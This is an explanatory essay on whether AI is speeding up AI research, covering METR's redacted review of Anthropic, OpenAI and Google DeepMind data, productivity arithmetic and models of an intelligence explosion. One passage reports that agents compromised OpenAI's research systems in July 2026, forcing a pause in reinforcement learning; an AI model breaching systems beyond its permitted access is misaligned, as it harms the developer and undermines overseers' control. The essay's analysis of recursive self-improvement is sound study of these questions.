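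METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check most of this. The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose which of its findings depended on the redacted material.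 Even full publication might not have settled the question, since much of the redacted evidence had, according to METR, several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

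The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but it attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra's summary of the policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models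 and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### How much of the change is due to AI?

Progress rose to 1.9 times the old pace. If the effects of the different causes add, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, and everything else accounts for 0.18. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the effects multiply instead, AI's effect alone is a factor of $1.9^{0.8}$, which is also about 1.7.

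The result depends much more on the two inputs than on whether the causes are added or multiplied. The table shows the pace that AI alone would have produced under other assumptions, with the causes added together.

| Measured ratio | Where the ratio comes from | If AI caused 50% | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative analysis | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers, not just Anthropic | 1.20 | 1.32 |
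| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | METR's highest alternative analysis | 1.95 | 2.52 |

METR's 80% was a guess about the acceleration it believed in, so the other rows only show how sensitive the answer is. In most of them, AI still has a noticeable effect.

Doubling the overall rate of progress also requires research itself to more than double its pace. Suppose growing compute supplied half of the earlier 15 points a year and still supplies 7.5. The contribution from better methods and data would then have risen from 7.5 points a year to 21.5, almost three times as much. METR similarly writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that other inputs would have to grow remarkably.

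Not everyone at Anthropic would put AI's share at 80%. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, counted 11 researchers quoted in METR's report, two of whom mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI.

Hiring and AI are also hard to separate in principle. If a new researcher runs ten agents, the resulting work depends on both the researcher and the agents, so an equation that adds up separate causes can't divide the credit correctly. METR's figure is best read as a judgment that most of the speed-up would disappear without AI. It doesn't follow that the other causes alone would have produced only the remaining 20%.

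### A jump, a slow start or a steeper slope?

Before METR's assessment, the argument was mostly about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026 and which scored far above the company's earlier models. It was the first model in a new family larger than Opus, previously the company's largest, and a one-off move to a larger model can raise scores without any change in the pace of research. At the time, Anthropic attributed the gains to human effort.

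In the formula above, this is a question about $J$. A 29-point gain in a year could be all steady progress, or it could be a five-point jump plus 24 points of steady progress. The acceleration is 1.9 in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

The evidence that progress did more than jump once at Mythos comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. As thezvi concedes, the public models alone could reasonably be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged slope. The unreleased models continue the steeper line beyond Mythos, and adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

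When dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, the data fitted well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to put Mythos to use, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay thinks progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently. There are too few models to choose confidently between these versions, but all of them include some acceleration after the jump. The doubts about Mythos therefore support a lower estimate of the acceleration than METR's, but not an estimate of zero.

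A slow start is a more serious problem because it affects the number METR divides by. If Anthropic's underlying pace before October 2025 was 20 points a year rather than 15, then 29 points a year is only 1.45 times as fast. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It says this ratio may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

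In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes a third explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor and overtook OpenAI's. If AI assistance had caused a second, separate acceleration, one might expect the industry's best scores to be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

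A delayed move to reinforcement learning would fit the public scores and METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. But METR also reports evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, which such a delay would not obviously explain. METR had Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Because Anthropic redacted so much, readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong that evidence is. A real acceleration at Anthropic seems likely on the public evidence, but accepting the 80% figure depends mostly on trusting METR.

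AECI could overstate or understate progress. It leans towards tasks whose answers a program can check, where reinforcement learning works best. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less certain about others. It also found signs that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than any of these ratios. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

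People are poor judges of whether AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers list real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* reports that the programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Tasks took them 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

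Most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. Programmers may still misjudge their speed, but the error was too small to explain the polls. If they believed that AI had cut their time to 80% when it had raised it to 119%, they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the reported 12 by 1.5 gives 8, still four times METR's estimate of the acceleration.

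Poor sampling may account for some of the rest. METR (2026) had already reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. Users who report the largest gains can also pull up an average. wunan cites an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, in which the median reported gain was a factor of 2 and the mean was above 3, but doubts both figures. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, estimates that AI was then speeding up engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026.

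Even an accurate 12 would not mean that models improve 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share $a$ of the time a project takes by a factor $s$ and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, five doing her own work and five waiting for experiments to finish on the company's processors. If she does her part 12 times as fast, the project takes about 5.4 weeks, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if her part took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. So a researcher could become twelve times as productive while progress only roughly doubles.

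Lines of code have a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as useful and concise as the old, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree.

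A common model from economics shows why an eightfold rise in code can become a much smaller rise in research. Let $K$ be the amount of code, $N$ the amount of other work, and $c$ the share of time that researchers originally spent on coding. Research output is then

$$R = K^{c} N^{1-c}$$

In this model, researchers divide their time the same way after coding becomes faster, so $N$ stays the same and output rises by a factor of $8^c$. That factor is 2.8 if coding took half their time, 2 if it took a third, and 1.5 if it took a fifth.

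Readers of Kwa's argument objected that work other than coding may be a bottleneck. In the extreme case, each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If the other work used to take half of researchers' time, they could not even double their output of useful code, because they would run out of time for the other work. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that much of it was of little use. One reader suggested that programmers now turn more ideas into code because coding takes little effort, but find good ideas about as often as before.

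The estimate falls quickly if some of the new code is waste. If only half of Anthropic's new code is as useful as the old, useful code has risen fourfold, and a researcher who spent half her time coding gets a factor of 2 instead of 2.8. There is some reason to suspect that the new code is worse. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the fixes by recent agents that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. Anthropic's figure counts only merged code, which excludes the worst cases, but merged code can still be longer than necessary.

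Anthropic's automation index, which tracks how much of its research and development Claude does, is also easy to misread as a measure of progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by thezvi, extended the index's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's internal research in mid-2027. That would change how the company does research, but the index could rise steadily without models improving any faster than before. By the formula for the ten-week project, fully automating half of the work gives a speed-up of at most 2, and automating 90% gives at most 10. The few tasks people still do therefore have a large effect on the pace, and they are probably the hardest to automate.

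### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's September 2026 report on research acceleration also mainly covers inputs. By mid-August, its research organization was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, that figure had been less than one. The median researcher used more than $600 of compute a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since records began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown a lot over the same period, so agents were not the only possible explanation for the increase.

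Task success is closer to a measure of results. OpenAI had an AI system review researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It kept only the tasks with a clear outcome. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

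This is consistent with OpenAI's announcement that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction. But people often deserve part of the credit when an agent succeeds at a long task. Better models may not be the only cause of the rising rates. Researchers choose what to give agents, and over seven months they may have learned which tasks suit agents and how to describe those tasks. To measure how much the models themselves improved, OpenAI could run its January and July models on the same past requests.

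People still supplied most of the direction. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's categories, which range from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. That share is an imperfect measure of who has the ideas, because an agent can propose a valuable experiment in two sentences and then write thousands of lines of code to run it. OpenAI also says that people judge which ideas and results to pursue.

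Researchers at OpenAI posted fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical support, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because so few people came. These changes are hard to explain by enthusiasm alone, and agents seem to have removed a real source of delay. OpenAI does not convert this into a rate of model improvement, and it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

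### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported the opposite of METR's result. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organizational investment.

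At least one leading laboratory had AI write most of its code without seeing its capability trend speed up. This is a counterexample to arguments that infer faster progress from the amount of code AI writes. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on research in general, because Google's index and AECI are different scales and an effect could take months to reach finished models.

But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. This is compatible with the October report if AI does a large share of the work that produces each gain but the gains don't arrive any faster. That could happen if improvements become harder to find and AI's help only makes up for this. The effect may also have become visible between October and November,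 or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October report was based on a measured trend, so it should carry more weight than a remark in an interview until the company publishes new figures.

The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic could be real, because companies can differ in how well they use agents. It could also come partly from the choice of baseline. If Anthropic's pace was unusually slow before late 2025 and Google DeepMind's was not, the two companies could have reported very different ratios even if AI helped them equally. A proper comparison would have to use the same index and dates for both companies and include their unreleased models.

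### How much comes from AI-generated training data?

The published figures do not separate AI-generated training data from other causes. A steeper AECI line combines the effects of agents that write research code, models that learn from their own checked answers, and text that larger models write for smaller ones. METR had access to figures on reinforcement learning and data efficiency, but the public findings do not include synthetic data's share of the gains. METR reports that it saw no evidence of a data shortage that would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months.

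Indirect evidence suggests that such data matters. In dprkay's version of the graph, recent Opus models improve by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. Opus would soon overtake Mythos at these rates, so dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up through distillation from Mythos, although distillation seems to be only part of the explanation. Anthropic has not confirmed the distillation.

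If nostalgebraist is right about the late arrival of reinforcement learning, self-generated data would explain much of the acceleration that METR measured. The model would then have contributed mainly by producing millions of attempts for a verifier to grade, and less by assisting researchers. METR's 80% figure refers to AI's use in research and development, so it would be too high under this explanation, even though an AI produced most of the new training data.

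OpenAI came close to a natural experiment on this question in July 2026. After agents compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that reinforcement learning ran on and paused such training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted its Astra model further. The number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning with models of that class fell by another 59% within a week, but other models took up about 85% of the lost work. OpenAI published how computing use changed but not how capability changed. Comparing Astra's expected and actual scores after the pause would have given some idea of how much its progress depended on training with self-generated data.

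## What do past gains say about future ones?

METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. To extrapolate from that record, we need to know whether each gain makes the next one larger or smaller.

### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

Suppose the first round of a loop adds 5 points on an open-ended scale such as the ECI, and each later round adds $q$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

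$$5\,(1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{n-1})$$

If $q$ is one half, the gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total approaches 10 points. If $q$ is one, every round adds 5 points. If $q$ is above one, growth accelerates.

| $q$ | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 13.6 | 43.9 | 50 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 16.6 | 286 | None |

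After three rounds, the last three rows differ by only three points, which chance can easily hide. Many published loops ran for five rounds or fewer, so their results can show a steep fall in the gains but aren't enough to distinguish a slow fall from steady growth.

Gains often shrink steeply from one round to the next. The four-billion-weight model that judged its own solutions to logic puzzles gained 9.7 points and then 2.6. If its gains kept shrinking at that ratio, its accuracy would level off at about 44%, and it reached 44.1% in the third round. The same calculation fails for R-Zero's model of that size, which gained 5.5 points and then 0.3. Its accuracy should have levelled off at 48.4%, but it rose to 49.1% and then dropped to 46.5%. The calculation can't predict such a drop because it assumes that every round brings a gain.

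The length of each round matters as much as the size of its gain. If every round doubles some ability and takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the length of a round, or generation time, rapidly approaches zero. Real rounds have a minimum length. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after pretraining, but nobody knows how far that can go.

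### When AI supplies the research effort

Models of AI-driven research use the same arithmetic, with each doubling of software efficiency as a round. Software efficiency, $A$, doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The returns parameter, $r$, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, $X$:

$$A = X^{r}$$

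With $r = 2$, doubling the total effort so far makes software four times as efficient. With $r = 1/2$, total effort has to quadruple for efficiency to double.

While people do the research, even a high $r$ doesn't cause an explosion, because better software doesn't create more researchers. This changes once AI does all the work. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same processors can run roughly twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the last one, but the workforce is twice as large, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

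$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

Forecasters care whether $r$ is above one because that determines whether each doubling is faster than the last. At $r = 1$, every doubling takes equally long. At $r = 2$, each takes 71% as long as the one before, and at $r = 1/2$, each takes twice as long.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. It takes efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, which gives $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$, exactly on the border.

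Other estimates are higher. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that software progress has probably outpaced research effort, which implies an $r$ above one. It measures effort by the number of human researchers, so it may attribute to them progress that came from growth in compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, got central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that at those values, with no other bottleneck, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months, but they stress that the uncertainty is substantial.

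Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the formula above, every doubling needs more effort than the last, whatever the value of $r$. An explosion depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce.

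### Experiments need processors

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and better software doesn't add processors. Suppose doubling the AI workforce, with experiment compute fixed, multiplies research output by only $2^s$, where $s$ is between zero and one. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{1/r - s}$ times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if $r$ is above $1/s$.

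Kwa guesses that Anthropic's overall research and development would go twice as fast once AI made its researchers about 3.5 times as productive. That corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.55, so $r$ would have to exceed 1.8. The table applies both versions of the formula to estimates of software progress collected by Cunningham and colleagues, assuming that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | $r$ | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | The same, with experiment compute fixed |
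|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| Pretraining, overall | 3 times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Two of the five estimates imply acceleration if experiments are unlimited, but only the highest does, by a small margin, if experiment compute is fixed. The first two rows also suggest that new methods mostly help at large scale. If so, better software will deliver smaller gains once training compute stops growing.

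The limit's true effect could be weaker or stronger than this. Chan and colleagues write that if larger training runs need proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and AI might get better at this.

### How strong is the loop now?

Before AI does all the research, the loop is weaker, because a better model adds only part of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues write its strength as a product:

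$$\text{strength} = r \times u \times 6.5$$

Here $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of ECI points that models gain when efficiency or training compute rises 2.7-fold. If the strength is above one, progress accelerates without more people or processors. With $r = 1$, each ECI point would have to add more than about 15% to research effort for this to happen.

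Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the productivity gain between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would come to only 9% per point, or a strength of about 0.56.

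The effect may have risen recently, which an average would not show. For example, productivity could have grown 1.3-fold over the first eight points and 3.1-fold over the last eight, for the same total of about fourfold. The effect per point would then have risen from 3% to 15%, which is right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

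In September 2026 Naam calculated that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall of that size would mean that AI had raised research effort only 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over those 16 points. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore depend on how far one trusts the staff's own figures.

Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* gives reasons to distrust past gains as a guide to future ones. Without human help, OpenAI's models finished only 86% of research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. OpenAI's token use per researcher also grew by a factor of 124, while the number of experiments per researcher grew by a factor of only 1.6. If output grows as a power of input, those figures give an exponent of about 0.1, so doubling the output takes about 1,000 times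 the input. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for research, because the agents also spent tokens on other work and one well-chosen experiment can be worth many careless ones.

Naam also objects to the assumption that a larger AI workforce keeps producing proportionally more. Chan and colleagues' calculation assumes that doubling effective research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. In the multi-agent tests Naam reviews, each doubling of the number of agents added at most a constant amount to their ability to solve harder problems, and often less. Such returns are too weak to sustain the loop. But effective labour also rises when each AI researcher gets better or faster, which these tests don't measure.

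METR's assessment, published after Naam's calculation, suggests a smaller shortfall. If AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, it must have raised research effort by even more. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute over the next 12 months. thezvi quotes METR's caveat that it is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

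Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) relays the objection that Anthropic's growth seems to come from its compute spending, which is growing even faster. METR does not think training compute caused the acceleration, but the objection still matters for a forecast because the pace could fall if Anthropic became unable to buy processors as quickly.

A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. In their example, two processes are necessary, but AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the compute, perfecting the one AI can improve will at most double overall efficiency, just as automating half of a research project can at most double its speed.

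### Will the data run out?

METR's 12 months cover mostly tasks with checkable answers, while the argument over data is about later years and other fields. Chan and colleagues write that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. This limit applies less to mathematics and programming, because models can learn from their own checked attempts. It may also apply less to AI research, since an agent can change a training program and measure the result. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

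People who make training data already describe a shortage. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds simulated tasks with automatic scoring for reinforcement learning, told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint. For example, training a model to resist hidden malicious instructions requires tasks written by skilled attackers, and few are available to hire. Tom Reed expects the need for data to slow an intelligence explosion. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data to begin would take months, and the first attempt to use it would fail.

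Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks better learning methods will remove most of this need. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice, so it must be possible to learn far more efficiently. He also expects money to help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. The driving example shows that such efficient learning exists, but not that AI researchers will soon learn to reproduce it, or that they can do so using only digital tasks.

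The record gives the sceptics some support. Training R1-Zero on checkable problems brought large gains in mathematics but almost none in software repair. However, this tested existing methods, and Davidson's argument depends on new ones.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued both sides of this question. He told Transformer that models would need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. In a later argument that Noahpinion quotes, he expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as exist today. His main reason is that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In both fields, progress comes from persistence and combining known ideas, and the results can be checked.

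If Patel is right about AI research but the sceptics are right about other fields, models would improve faster and faster at research on algorithms, mathematics and programming, but at roughly the old rate on messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

### Two forecasts from the same record

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20% in a November debate, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of an explosion above 50% and thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

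They disagree mainly about how long the feedback would last on a fixed supply of processors and human data. Erdil describes a scenario with about ten years of progress in six months, but thinks the evidence is too weak to show that this is likely. If software efficiency triples in a normal year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 59,000. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better methods cut the compute needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The scenario requires a gain about 80 times as large, without the growth in compute that accompanied the earlier gain. Kokotajlo expects current weaknesses, such as models' need for so much data, to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

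An estimate of $r$ from past years can't settle this, because nobody has observed $r$ at efficiencies far above today's. A value of 1.5 could hold for three doublings, which would be an eightfold improvement, or for 16, which would be a 65,000-fold one.

### How did earlier forecasts do?

Predictions about synthetic data have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. The gloomiest predictions of model collapse assumed that developers would discard their real data or train on unchecked text, but developers kept their real data and checked much of the synthetic text. Predictions that models would soon write all the training data they needed have not come true either, and developers were still paying for human expertise in 2026.

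Forecasts of AI progress in general have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

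| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |

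The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters made much smaller errors in fields where answers are hard to check. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Forecasters seem to have underestimated what reinforcement learning would do where answers are easy to check, but this doesn't justify applying the same correction to every forecast.

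Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated equal point gains on a benchmark as equal progress. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark with very low scores may be only a few doublings from saturation.

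Forecasts of AI's effect on research were also too low. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of the total acceleration is about 2 times, or about 1.7 times counting only AI's share, though METR said a value as low as 1.3 would not surprise it. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would grow three times as fast by 2029. It is too early to score these forecasts, and METR's newer figure can't be used to do so because it covers one company and measures capability rather than effective compute.

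Forecasts can also fail for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report put human-level AI around the 2050s. In 2023 Davidson added self-improvement to the model, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that even 2043 now looks late, although self-improvement has barely begun to have an effect, so most of the error must have come from the ordinary inputs to progress.

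A rapid gain is a poor guide to the future if it came from a source that is running out. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more processors. Once the share reaches 50%, the amount can at most double, and after that it can grow only as fast as total compute. METR's figures for Anthropic had not shown the slowdown by October 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

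AlphaZero's few hours of chess training are an even worse guide to future gains, though the comparison is popular. AI systems that improve AI research have no exact rules to learn from. They have to wait for experiments, interpret noisy results and find new ideas after the easy ones are gone. The NanoGPT speed contests, where agents soon ran out of improvements near the human record, are a closer comparison.
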